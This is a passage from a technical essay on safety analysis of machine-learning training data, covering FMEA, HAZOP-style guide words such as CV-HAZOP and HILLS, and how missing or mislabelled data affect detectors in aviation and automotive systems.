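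The "major" rating for a missed wire is debatable. In its favour, most helicopters fly without such a camera, so a silent failure leaves the pilot roughly no worse off than most other pilots. But pilots are not a very reliable backup. Feerst told Careless that in 60 percent of strikes the pilot never saw the wire, and Vertical Magazine reports that even pilots who have spotted the poles often cannot see the wire until impact. A pilot who trusts the camera may also look out less carefully or fly lower.

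When a strike does happen, it is often severe. Aviation Week reports an FAA study covering 1994 to 2004 in which 41 of 124 civil helicopter wire strikes (about a third) were fatal. Careless puts the figure at half or more. On either figure, someone could reasonably rate every missed wire as hazardous.

The choice of rating affects certification. In civil aviation, a component whose failure is hazardous normally has to meet assurance level B, while one whose failure is major has to meet level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only machine learning applications that avoid levels A and B. If the hazard assessment rated all missed wires as hazardous, the company might be unable to certify its system in Europe for the time being, so it has a reason to prefer the lower rating. The data FMEA cannot determine which rating is correct, because it takes its rating from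 the hazard assessment.

Accident records can also help an analyst decide which rows to write. NASA's *Civil helicopter wire strike assessment study* examined about 208 accidents from the 1970s and found that 83 percent of the strikes happened in bright, clear weather. In the later FAA study, 86 percent of the fatal accidents happened in clear weather with good visibility. Helicopters do much of their low flying in good weather, so these figures do not show that clear air is more dangerous than fog. But they suggest that a team with a limited budget should make sure it has the difficult clear-weather scenes, such as wires against forest, before it collects scenes with fog.

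### From the rows back to the aircraft

A full table could be very long. The borrowed sample in the paper comes from a computer vision checklist with 1,469 entries. Carter and colleagues therefore suggest condensing the finished table into a failure modes and effects summary, which groups together failures that have the same effect. The four rows of the example reduce to two lines:

| Effect on the flight | Failures in the data | Worst severity |
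|---|---|---|
| No warning, or a late one | No wires against forest; no low sun; marker balls in every image with wires | Hazardous |
| Display shows a wire as too short | Partial labels | Hazardous |

An engineer who works on the safety of the whole helicopter can use these two lines without knowing how the model learned.

The second line also reveals a gap in the hazard assessment, which listed three failures: a missed wire in ordinary conditions, a missed wire when the pilot cannot see, and a false warning. Nobody had considered a display that shows a wire in the right place but makes it too short. This may be worse than no warning because it could lead a pilot to turn towards the part of the wire that is not shown. The analyst has to report the new failure to the team that wrote the assessment, which would set the official rating. One remedy is for the display to show a general warning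 for the whole area ahead and never suggest a way past the wire.

This is what Carter and colleagues mean by tracing in both directions. Severity passes down from the aircraft to the data, so developers know which images they need most. New failures and new design requirements, such as the changed display and the "unavailable" message, pass back up. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 similarly emphasises a two-way link between each safety requirement on the AI system and the matching requirements on the data set, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

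The links matter again whenever the data change. Carter and colleagues want developers to re-examine the data requirements, the system safety requirements and the operational design domain after any update, and to revise the tests to match. They cite a saying among machine learning engineers, "changing anything changes everything". When the company adds forest images and retrains, all the weights can shift, so the model may get worse at river crossings. The team therefore has to repeat the river tests as well as run the new forest ones.

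Once the data exist, developers compare them with the table. If they find a gap, they can create synthetic images, add a requirement to another part of the system, or use another remedy. Carter and colleagues want them to record any remaining gap and report it to the certification authority. Suppose the company obtains evening images in summer but none of low sun over snow. It would report this gap, explain that the system shows "unavailable" in that situation, and identify the test that confirms the message appears.

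They do not discuss what the authority should do with such a report. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants data to cover the whole domain of valid inputs, and EASA wants developers to curate and document their data sets to avoid critical gaps. These expectations leave limited room for open gaps, so a company would probably have to exclude the uncovered condition from the system's permitted use. It would at least have a precedent for discussing its data with a regulator. When Collins Aerospace sought FAA agreement on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, it submitted a paper describing the intended operating conditions, the data sets and how it had collected them. That function only gives advice, and Collins chose it because the risk was low.

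### Where single rows fall short

The example also shows that considering one failure at a time can miss a gap, because the rows interact even when each has a sensible disposition. Suppose the company responds to the forest row by filming wooded valleys, but picks the valleys from its list of marked wires. The data set would then include wires in forest, but still no bare wire against trees, which may be the hardest kind to see.

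Abbaspour and colleagues list missed interactions and the amount of work required among the weaknesses of FMEA, and recommend combining it with other methods. In a fault tree, for example, an analyst starts from an accident such as a wire strike and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Pairwise coverage measures from software testing would also expose the missing combination here, if someone had recorded each image's background and whether it showed balls.

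### A table of process steps instead

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, describes a table whose rows are steps in the development process. The self-driving truck company Torc Robotics published the method in 2025. It adapts the process FMEA that car makers use on their production lines, where a manufacturer might list everything that could go wrong when a worker tightens a bolt. The ML FMEA lists what could go wrong at each of eleven steps of machine learning, from requesting and collecting data, through training and deployment, to analysing feedback from the model in use.

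For each step, their template lists possible failures, causes and known remedies. In one row for preprocessing, the guide word is "missing" and the cause is poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model. The remedy is a standard procedure for cleaning data. The team then scores each row for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide which rows to deal with first.

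*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) had already applied an FMEA to each step of a medical machine learning process, using the same three kinds of score. The main practical advantage of the Torc template is that it comes filled in, so a team can use it as a checklist on the first day.

The two kinds of table would find different problems in the power-line project.

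| Problem | Data FMEA | Torc's ML FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| No wires against forest | Has its own row, with the effect on the flight | General advice to collect diverse data and rare cases |
| Partial labels | Has its own row, with the effect on the flight | General advice to clean up labels |
| Marker balls in every image with wires | Has its own row, with the effect on the flight | Advice to consult experts, who might notice |
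| Images arrive late, after the trees have lost their leaves | Found only if the analyst lists foliage as an attribute | Listed under requesting and collecting data |
| Dirt on the lens during one flight | Found only if the analyst examines the camera signal | Listed under validating data |
| Test images that depend on the training images | Not a failure of any one attribute | Listed under validating the model |
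| No way to return to the previous model after a bad update | Outside the table | Listed under deployment |

Finding the first three problems requires knowledge of wires and flying. A team could follow Torc's advice to sample "a wide variety of scenarios" in good faith and still film only river crossings, because the template cannot list the scenarios that matter for a particular product. A ready-made list works well for the last four problems, which are common to many projects. Without one, an analyst who thinks only about what the images show might never consider what happens after a bad update.

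Some of the template's remedies are a weak match for the failures they are paired with. For inadequate feature engineering, meaning a poor choice of the model's inputs, the template suggests documenting all data transformations. Documentation helps people trace a mistake but does not improve the choice of inputs. For delays in importing data, which could leave a model with outdated information, the template suggests data-quality checks. A team that treats the template as complete could fill in the whole table and still leave some risks untreated.

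The methods cover different things, so a project could reasonably use both. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a similar division, with an FMEA for failures in the data set, such as labelling errors and omitted scenarios, and a process FMEA for collection, annotation and validation. Schmitt and colleagues also present their method as one part of a larger safety case, but they do not test it in the paper and leave a proof of concept to future work.

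### What the 2023 proposal leaves undone

Carter and colleagues did not test their method either. They analyse no data set of their own, and they take their sample table from CV-HAZOP, the computer vision checklist. The table lists a location, a guide word, the consequences and the risk, but it was not written for training data and does not trace the effects of a fault through a trained model. They acknowledge that analysts would still have to add the expected effect on the model and, once they have the data to estimate it, the probability of each effect.

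The proposal also lacks a scheme for rating rows. Severity can come from the hazard assessment, as in the power-line example, but analysts then have no way to rank two gaps of equal severity. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that an FMEA may not be the best choice and mention an alternative, the Data Safety Assurance Level, which is a scale in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) data safety guidance. They present the proposal as a way to start a discussion and ask the safety community for improvements.

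There has been little discussion of the data FMEA, and no published study appears to have applied it to an actual data set. The same four people had presented a companion paper, *Concerns with using Machine Learning in Airworthiness Applications* (Carter, Rupert and colleagues, 2023), a month earlier. A later paper by a partly different team, *Navigating Airworthiness Concerns with Deploying AI/ML Applications* (Carter, Scales and colleagues, 2024), covers the hardware that runs a trained model. It discusses the difficulty of certifying graphics processors and suggests alternatives such as programmable chips.

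Others have had related ideas, mostly in less detail. A US defence webinar, DSIAC's *Adpated Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), includes hazard identification for safety data in its diagram of an AI system's life cycle. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers data, models, software tools and organisations. It lists missing data and label noise as causes of failure, and pairs causes with signals that would reveal them and controls that would limit them. An engineer who used it for the power-line camera would know to look for missing data, but would still have to work out that images of wires against trees were missing.

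That step is also the least developed part of the original proposal. Carter and colleagues explain what to do with a failure once it is in the table, but give no procedure of their own for identifying failures. In the constructed example, three of the four rows came from a plan that happened to specify the route and the hours, and the fourth came from a written instruction to annotators. If the plan had asked only for "20,000 varied images of wires", the same gaps could have occurred, but the analyst would have had much less information to help identify them.

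## Finding deviations with guide words

The gaps in the power-line plan were easy to spot because it specified a route and a time of day. An analyst whose plan specifies only "varied images" needs another way to think of forests and low sun, such as a HAZOP. In a HAZOP, the analyst describes a process as a set of parts, lists the properties of each part, and applies every guide word to every property. Many of the resulting phrases, such as "less transparency", sound odd, and most of the work is deciding what each one could mean.

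In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues brought the method to computer vision in 2015. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA, which Carter and colleagues started from, because engineers can use HAZOP when they know little about a system. They also thought guide words prompt ideas in a way the other methods do not.

### A model of how an image comes about

Zendel and colleagues trace information through a vision system much as a HAZOP team traces a liquid through the pipes of a chemical plant. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into numbers for an algorithm. They define a hazard as anything that destroys or distorts information along the way. This is broader than the safety engineer's definition, since an overexposed image counts even if it could never hurt anyone.

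The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, the camera's electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has parameters, and the model has 52 in total. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation), and particles.

Zendel and colleagues applied 17 guide words to each of 52 parameters, which gave 884 combinations. Seven of the guide words are standard in any HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". They added five for space, such as "close/remote", and five for time, such as "faster/slower". For each combination, the analysts wrote down what it could mean, what would follow, and how that could spoil the result. The four entries shown here are slightly simplified.

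| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Too much light in the scene | Overexposed objects |
| Medium, particles | Faster | Particles move faster than expected | The particles blur | Blurred particles hide the scene |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | Reflections are larger than expected | The algorithm treats a mirrored scene as real |
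| Algorithm, models | Part of | The models are incomplete | The system uses incomplete model data | Missed or false detections |

According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine computer vision experts a year. Several people worked through each location separately before they compared results. Some combinations made no sense to anyone, while others had several meanings. The team ended up with 947 meaningful entries.

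### From "less transparency" to a data requirement

Sahu and Carlan's coverage figure did not show that fog was missing, because nobody had listed fog. An analyst with this model does not have to remember fog, because going through the medium's parameters leads to "medium / less / transparency". In a later version of the checklist, this entry means that the medium is optically thicker than expected, and the matching image shows fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance.

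This is still only an idea for an image. An analyst could turn it into a data requirement for the car that brakes for pedestrians as follows. The figures are invented, except those that come from physics.

1. **Check the operational design domain.** The manufacturer allows automatic braking in fog, so the entry applies.
2. **Trace the effect on the car.** The detector could miss a pedestrian until the car is too close to stop. The severity comes from the functional hazard assessment.
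3. **Find the distance that matters.** At 60 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on a damp road needs about 36 metres to stop.
4. **Work out what the camera sees there.** Suppose visibility is 100 metres, in the sense that an object at that distance keeps 2 percent of its contrast. Contrast falls exponentially in even fog, so a pedestrian at distance d keeps a share of 0.02^(d/100). That is about 68 percent at 10 metres and 24 percent at 36.
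5. **Write the requirement.** The training data set must include at least 500 different pedestrians, 35 to 60 metres away, in fog with visibility of 80 to 200 metres, both by day and in headlamps at night.

Without the third and fourth steps, the developers might ask for "500 images of fog" and receive 500 images of pedestrians ten metres away, where fog makes little difference. The 500 is only a starting guess, so the developers would have to train the detector, test it on separate foggy images, and collect more training images if it fails.

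The other guide words lead to similar deviations. "Part of" might suggest a bank of fog that covers half the road. The later checklist has a similar entry for a scene with many particles in one half and none in the other. A detector that works in uniform fog might still fail when a person steps out of a fog bank.

### Whether the entries identify difficult images

Zendel and colleagues tested their list on stereo vision. A stereo algorithm finds the same point in pictures from two side-by-side cameras and uses the shift in its position between the pictures to calculate its distance. Six experts, some of them new to the list, read all 947 entries. They judged 289 relevant to the task and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone.

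They then searched three public data sets for the relevant hazards and outlined the areas that showed them. Two of the sets, both called Middlebury, contain indoor scenes, and the third, KITTI, contains street scenes. Six algorithms processed the images. If the outlined areas were difficult, the algorithms should have made more errors there than elsewhere.

*Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, a doctoral thesis (Zendel, 2023), reprints the extended version of the experiment. Error rates inside the outlines were 1.07 to 2.31 times those for whole images. Boxes of the same size in random places gave about the same error rates as whole images, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the result. Over all three data sets, the difference between outlined areas and whole images was statistically significant for five of the six algorithms. The sixth showed the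 same trend but did not reach significance.

This is decent evidence for the entries that the experts could find. Most of those concerned overexposure, underexposure, occlusion and surfaces without texture, which are familiar problems in stereo vision. Many effects of the medium did not appear in any of the three data sets, so the experiment provides little evidence about entries such as fog.

KITTI's true distances come from a laser scanner, which performs poorly on many of the same reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces as the cameras do. The scanner supplied true distances for 46 percent of the pixels overall but only 37 percent of those inside the outlines. A condition can thus both make a model fail and remove the measurements that would reveal the failure.

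In 2017, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*. They left out most entries that concern time, began with about 750 generic entries, and quickly discarded those outside the scope of stereo vision. They discussed the remaining 350 and reduced them to 117 specific descriptions. They then looked for at least one example of each in five groups of data sets: Middlebury, KITTI, HCI, and the computer-generated Sintel and Freiburg sets. An example counted only if the affected area was reasonably large, for instance a sixty-fourth of the image, and had known distances.

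The five groups together contained 48 of the 117 hazards, with no more than 16 in any one group. Another 50 hazards belonged to no group. The remaining 19 were presumably those that the analysts disputed or could not evaluate.

The researchers also sorted all the images by how many pixels each algorithm got wrong. Hazard images generally made up a larger share of the difficult images, where at least a fifth of the pixels were wrong, than of the easy ones. In Sintel, 13 hazard images separated good algorithms from bad about as well as 13 random images did, and the hazards also explained each failure.

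The selection method partly explains this. When several images showed the same hazard, the analysts preferred one that showed only that hazard. If there was none, they chose the one with the strongest and largest effect, which was likely to be difficult anyway. The experiments also had no comparison group of experts who chose difficult images without a checklist. They therefore show that experts with the checklist can pick out difficult images, but not how much the guide words helped them.

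The 50 missing hazards are the stronger argument for guide words, because nobody can find them by looking through the images. Zendel and colleagues published 32 of them as suggestions for new data sets, including a rainbow in mist, a lens with dried mud on it and a cracked lens. They divided the suggestions into border cases, in which the algorithm should still produce something useful, and negative test cases, in which it should report that it cannot.

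This division is useful for training data too. A border case such as thin fog calls for more samples. For a cracked lens, a separate check on the camera may work better than adding thousands of pictures taken through cracked lenses.

### Why the counts differ

The reported size of this checklist varies between papers. Carter and colleagues give 1,469 entries, about 55% more than the 947 of 2015.

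| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 884 | Combinations of 52 parameters and 17 guide words |
| 947 | Entries that the experts judged meaningful in 2015 |
| 289 | Entries among the 947 that the experts judged relevant to stereo vision |
| 117 | Specific stereo entries in the 2017 checklist |
| 1,470 | Entries in the full list online, according to Zendel's thesis |

Zendel does not explain the gap between 947 and 1,470. One plausible explanation is that the online list also includes combinations that the experts judged meaningless. Every entry has an identification number, and by 2017 these numbers had already reached at least 1,350.

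The figures 1,469 and 1,470 probably differ because the numbering starts at 0. A list of 1,470 entries would end at number 1,469, and Carter and colleagues may have taken that last number for the total. Neither figure is a count of distinct dangers, so a developer should not use either as the denominator of a coverage score.

### From test data to training data

The 2017 paper claims that the method also works for composing training data, but its experiments examined only test data for stereo algorithms. Nearly all of those algorithms followed rules written by people, and only one that the paper lists, MC-CNN, was a trained neural network.

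Some of the list is likely to carry over. For example, fog hides a pedestrian from a trained detector for the same physical reason that it hides a wall from a stereo algorithm. But several entries don't apply directly to a single-camera detector because they describe problems specific to stereo matching, such as two objects of different sizes that the matching procedure can't distinguish.

Training also needs more data than testing. A single image is enough to tick off an entry in a test checklist, but Zendel and colleagues say that representative statistics need more, and training more still. More fundamentally, showing that a condition is difficult for a finished algorithm does not show that adding examples of it to the training data would help, which can only be found out by retraining a model.

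The later work in Zendel's thesis comes closer to doing so. WildDash, published in 2018, is a set of road scenes from around the world for testing semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The researchers adapted CV-HAZOP to this task and grouped the entries into ten clusters, including blur, underexposure, reflections on the windscreen, and particles (fog, rain and snow). They marked each cluster as absent, low or high in every image. The hidden part of the set has 141 ordinary test images and 15 negative ones, such as an aquarium and an upside-down street.

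They trained the same type of network on three different training data sets and measured how well its areas overlapped the true ones.

| Training data | Training images | Score on WildDash's hidden test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, streets in central Europe | 2,975 | 15.4% |
| Part of Mapillary Vistas, streets worldwide | About the same | 27.4% |
| All public Mapillary Vistas training images | 18,000 | 29.8% |

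Replacing the European images with a similar number from around the world added 12 percentage points. Using roughly six times as many worldwide images added only 2.4 more. This supports the view that the content of the images can matter more than their number. But nobody had chosen the Mapillary images with guide words, so the result is not evidence for the checklist.

The researchers also calculated the impact of each cluster. With S for the model's score on the images at a given level, the published results follow

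impact = 1 − min(S_low, S_high) / max(S_none, S_low)

although the paper prints the formula with "none" and "high" swapped. For overexposure, the scores were 32.2 with none, 23.5 at the low level and 17.0 at the high level, so the impact was 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47. For particles it was just 0.03, which seems to suggest that fog hardly matters. The researchers suspected the grouping, because they had put fog and heavy rain together with light snowfall. Their analysis had identified fog as a separate condition, and the clustering hid it again. Developers who merge rows of a hazard table to save effort can easily do the same.

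WildDash 2, published in 2022, has more than 5,000 images and provides the closest thing to a test on training data. The researchers further trained a model already trained on Mapillary, using 3,618 Mapillary images and 3,618 WildDash 2 images, the latter chosen partly for their visual hazards. The model's score, which now also measured how well it separated individual objects, rose from 37.6 to 42.2 percent on the WildDash 2 benchmark but fell from 35.1 to 34.1 percent on Mapillary's validation images.

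| Hazard | Loss of performance before the extra training | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 28.4% | 11.0% |
| Particles | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Windscreen dirt and reflections | 28.7% | 26.3% |

These results are encouraging, but the model might have improved with any new images from the same collection as the benchmark, since they share the same kinds of dashboard camera, wide range of countries and labelling rules. To isolate the effect of the hazards, the researchers would have needed to train a second model on an equal number of images chosen at random from the same videos. A misjudged patch of road and a missed child also count equally in the scores if they change the average by the same amount, so a safety engineer would still have to work out how the remaining errors affect the car.

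### Guide words for the data set itself

CV-HAZOP models a scene and a camera. It has no location for the person who draws the bounding boxes or the program that discards blurred images, so an analyst who uses it alone may never ask about labels. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) covers data preparation with a method called HILLS, and illustrates it with an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock.

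HILLS divides the analysis into three levels. The system level covers the robot's hardware, its users and the flow of data between its parts. The second level covers the development process, with separate entries for collecting, labelling and preparing data. The third level covers groups of layers inside the model. Qi and colleagues call a problem on the two lower levels a latent hazard, because it can do harm only through the rest of the system.

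Some traditional guide words needed new meanings in HILLS. In a chemical plant, "less" may mean too little water, whereas here it means less data. "Part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. HILLS also adds five words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

For labelling, the guide word "wrong" leads to the deviation "wrong label". The cause is an annotator's mistake, the latent hazard is low prediction accuracy, and the remedies include checking the labels and requiring a minimum reliability for critical objects. "Incapable" leads to the same latent hazard, but the cause is incomplete data. More careful annotation can therefore correct a wrong label but cannot make up for missing data, such as a person the camera failed to capture.

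HILLS is weaker at finding absent attributes. A developer who reads "less data" learns that there may be too little of something, but not whether it is fog, forests or something else. "Low prediction accuracy" is also a vague effect because it does not identify the objects that the robot would miss. An analyst could use CV-HAZOP's model to examine what the samples show and HILLS to examine how people produce them.

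Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has a wider scope, covering safety-related data of all kinds, from the layout of railway signals to the position of underwater obstructions. It contains the assurance levels that Carter and colleagues mention as an alternative to FMEA. The club issued version 4.0 in three volumes in February 2026. The second volume of *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) explains how to apply the guidance, and its abstract lists bias, poisoning and omission as problems in machine-learning data.

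An earlier edition, from SCSC (2022), added "insufficient" to its HAZOP guide words. It also introduced a "Goldilocks" property, meaning that there should be neither too much data nor too little. "Insufficient" is useful alongside "less" because it prompts analysts to check whether the plan asked for enough data, as well as whether the plan was met. If a plan asks for 200 night images and the photographers deliver 200, the data set does not have less than expected, but 200 may still be insufficient for a safe detector.

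The following table applies guide words to the pedestrian detector's training data. It combines the standard words with a few from CV-HAZOP and the later sets. The examples are invented.

| Guide word | What to look for in the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | A condition that no sample shows | No pedestrians in fog |
| Insufficient | Enough samples for the plan but too few for safe operation | 200 people in wheelchairs, as planned, but the detector still misses many |
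| More | A condition so common that the model comes to expect it | Nearly all the pedestrians are on pavements |
| As well as | Something that always accompanies the object | Every child is holding an adult's hand |
| Part of | Only some views, or an incomplete label | The boxes cover people's bodies but leave out the prams they push |
| Reverse | A label that means the opposite of the truth | Annotators mark a road worker as "background" |
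| Other than | A substitute for the real thing | Actors in clean clothes stand in for people at a crash scene |
| Where else | The right object in too few places | No pedestrians beside a broken-down car on a motorway |
| Late | Data that no longer match the world | The images predate electric scooters |
| Perturbed | Samples that someone has altered on purpose | An attacker has removed boxes from people in yellow jackets |

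With a row like "as well as", an analyst would have caught the marker balls in the power-line example, because the row leads directly to things that appear alongside every wire.

Guide words work only with a parameter, since "no" by itself could refer to anything absent from the data. As in an FMEA, analysts examine one deviation at a time, so they can miss combinations such as a wheelchair user in fog.

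### When analysts read the same entry differently

The main weakness of guide words is their ambiguity. Zendel and colleagues report that analysts can interpret one generic entry in considerably different ways. For stereo vision, "Object less complex than expected" became a simple object without texture, such as a grey ball. For a pedestrian detector, one analyst might reasonably think of a person in a plain dark coat and another of an empty street, which would lead to different images.

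The guide word "less" can suggest opposite conditions, depending on whether it is applied to the medium as a whole or to one of its parameters. The 2015 paper illustrates the word with a medium that is thinner than expected, which suggests clear air, but "less transparency" describes a thicker medium, such as fog.

Choosing guide words also takes judgement, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. They try to connect problems on different levels of HILLS by looking for shared guide words. For example, "no action" at the system level may be the main reason for "no localisation" in the middle level. This works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. If one writes "invalid" where another writes "wrong", Qi and colleagues can miss the connection, so they leave alternative methods for future work.

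A specialised checklist, the 2017 study's main remedy, reduces the problem. For each generic entry, the team decides whether it applies to the task, agrees on one description, and states as precisely as possible what an image must show. The team then removes duplicates. Zendel and colleagues found that a list still needs revision after its first use, because misunderstandings appear only when people try to match entries to images. Ryan Conmy and colleagues likewise had to adapt the guide words for their study of diabetes patients' records.

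KITTI's results show how much the checklist's wording can matter. In 2015 the experts found 76 of the 289 relevant hazards in KITTI, or 26 percent. In 2017 they examined a larger version of KITTI with the shorter checklist and found 14 of 117, or 12 percent. The share fell because the team had merged duplicates, sharpened the descriptions and set stricter conditions for a match, not because the data had become worse. A claim that a data set "covers 70 percent of hazards" therefore means little unless the reader knows which checklist was used.

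At least two people examined each data set in the 2017 study, and the team removed disputed entries before comparing the algorithms. Removing them made sense for an experiment that needed clear examples, but it would be risky in a safety analysis, because analysts may disagree about an entry when its danger is hard to see. A better rule is to keep both interpretations as separate rows until someone shows that one is harmless. For the "less complex" entry, the developers would collect examples of people in plain dark coats as well as empty streets, or explain why they need only one.

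Software can do some of the searching once people have agreed on the descriptions. For WildDash 2, the researchers trained ten image classifiers, one for each cluster of hazards, to find suitable images in large amounts of video. They estimate that the classifiers cut the effort of finding interesting images about tenfold for six of the ten clusters.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Affected images it marked as free of the hazard | Unaffected images it flagged by mistake |
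|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 78.5% | 6 of 149 | 170 of 910 |
| Variations (unusual vehicles or clothing) | 94.4% | 56 of 64 | 2 of 997 |

The classifier for unusual vehicles and clothing has the higher accuracy but is nearly useless for this job, because these cases are so rare that it can score well by almost never reporting them. The underexposure classifier raises many false alarms, but a person can dismiss those quickly, and it misses few dark images. Neither classifier can find a kind of hazard that nobody has defined for it.

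Language models could help at an earlier stage, by drafting possible meanings for all 884 combinations or by rewriting a generic checklist for a new task. But drafting is the easy part, and a long list of plausible entries could give analysts more to read. Several runs of one model are also a poor substitute for several analysts, because the runs are likely to miss the same things. To check the benefit, developers could delete known conditions, such as fog or low sun, from an old data plan and give it to two groups of analysts, one with a model's help and one without. They would then count how many deleted conditions each group recovered and how many useless entries it had to read.

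## What absent and incorrect attributes do to a trained model

Guide words can lead an analyst to write "no pedestrians in fog" in a failure table, but the analyst must then fill in the effect on the model. The effect is harder to determine, because a detector may work in a condition missing from its training data and fail in one that appears in thousands of training images. Simple arithmetic and a growing number of experiments help predict which will happen.

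### How a rare condition disappears in the average

Divide pedestrians into groups that do not overlap, such as wheelchair users and everyone else. A detector's overall miss rate is then

E = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₙeₙ

where f is a group's share of all pedestrians and e is the miss rate within that group. Suppose 0.2 percent of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector misses half of them, but only 2 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.002 × 0.50 + 0.998 × 0.02 = 0.02096, or about 2.1 percent. Among 100,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 100 of the 200 wheelchair users and 1,996 other people. If the developers found every wheelchair user, the rate would fall only to 2.0 percent. They could get the same improvement by finding 100 of the other 1,996, which is probably easier.

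A condition's share can differ between the training data, the test set and the road. Training reduces the sum of each condition's miss rate weighted by its share of the training data, while the danger depends on the shares on the road. A condition absent from the training data has a share of zero, so its miss rate could be 5 percent or 100 percent without changing that sum.

Real detectors show the same effect. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight existing detectors on street images and labelled 20,115 of the pedestrians as adults or children. On average, the detectors missed 23.8 percent of the adults and 43.9 percent of the children. Only 591 of those labelled were children, so the overall miss rate works out at 24.3 percent, barely above the rate for adults.

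Average accuracy can also make failures look random. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in larger systems, describes a driverless train whose obstacle detector is 99.99 percent accurate on average but consistently fails to recognise wheelchair users. A spare part helps when parts fail more or less independently, as metal axles do. But a trained model usually gives the same output for the same input, and models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so a second detector trained on the same images is a weak backup.

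### What training leaves undecided

A much simplified detector shows how an absent condition can cause a miss. It gives points for clues in an image and reports a pedestrian if the total is above 4. All its training images come from daytime. Every pedestrian in them has an upright shape and a shadow at the feet, and nothing else in the images has either. Training could end with either of these scoring rules:

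| Points for the shape | Points for the shadow | Total by day | Total at night, without a shadow | Result at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Detected |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Missed |

Both rules are perfect on the training data, and no daylight image favors the rule that works at night. Learning the second rule is an example of shortcut learning, like treating snow as evidence of a bear. A model is more likely to use a shortcut that is easy to learn. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) cites experiments in which Jabbour and others used image filters to plant false clues in chest X-rays. The models became more biased when the clues were easier to pick up.

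Extrapolation, in which a model has to respond to something outside its training data, causes a different problem. Suppose the detector also has a weight for headlamp glare. In a standard model of this kind (logistic regression), each sample changes the weight of clue j in proportion to

(p − y) × xⱼ

where p is the predicted probability of a pedestrian, y is 1 if there is one and 0 if not, and xⱼ is the strength of the clue. Glare has a strength of zero in every daylight image, so its weight never moves from its starting value. At night the glare appears, and the detector multiplies it by a number that training has never corrected. The result might be harmless or it might cancel out the pedestrian's shape.

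Real networks learn their own clues from pixels, and nobody can list them all, but the same two problems arise and need different remedies. To stop a network from using shadows as a shortcut for detecting pedestrians, developers need images of pedestrians without shadows, which they could take on an overcast day, and of shadows without pedestrians, which they could take on a sunny one. To train the network's response to glare, they need images with glare.

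### When a gap does no harm

The most direct way to measure the effect of a group's absence from the training data is to remove the group, keep the number of samples the same, and train again. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, did this with chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits. They further trained (fine-tuned) models that had already learned the task. For each attribute, they made eleven fine-tuning sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

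The chest X-ray model diagnosed older patients equally well whether or not the fine-tuning set included any. The skin model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when fine-tuned without any of them. Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for such differences: a group was rare in the earlier training data, the model started out worse on it, or the two classes were unevenly represented within it. None consistently predicted which groups would benefit from more samples.

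They propose that the effect depends on how the model represents the groups internally. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before its final layer makes a decision. If older and younger patients with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, a decision rule learned from younger patients will also work for older ones.

Alloula and colleagues make this precise with the total variation distance, the largest difference between two groups in how often their lists fall within any one region. Suppose daytime and night-time pedestrians differ by at most 3 percentage points for any region. The final layer in effect marks out one region as "pedestrian". If 98 percent of all pedestrians fall inside it, at least 95 percent of night-time pedestrians must too, however few night images the developers used to train that layer. This guarantee applies only if the earlier layers stay fixed.

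Their experiment is weaker evidence about complete absence than the 0 percent figure suggests, because the starting models had learned from a random part of the full data set and so had probably already seen every group. Measuring the distance between groups also requires some samples of both. Still, an analyst who suspects that a lack of night images is harmless could collect a few hundred and compare the model's internal representations of them with those of daytime images before paying for thousands more.

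Comparisons between existing data sets seem to show a much simpler relationship between a group's share of the data and its results. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of ill patients a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct.

| Data set | Age group | Share of patients | F1 score |
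|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Under 40 | 6.3% | 0.339 |
| CheXpert | Under 40 | 19.1% | 0.436 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Under 40 | 31.8% | 0.622 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 65 and over | 11.9% | 0.470 |
| CheXpert | 65 and over | 32.3% | 0.557 |
| PadChest | 65 and over | 62.6% | 0.702 |

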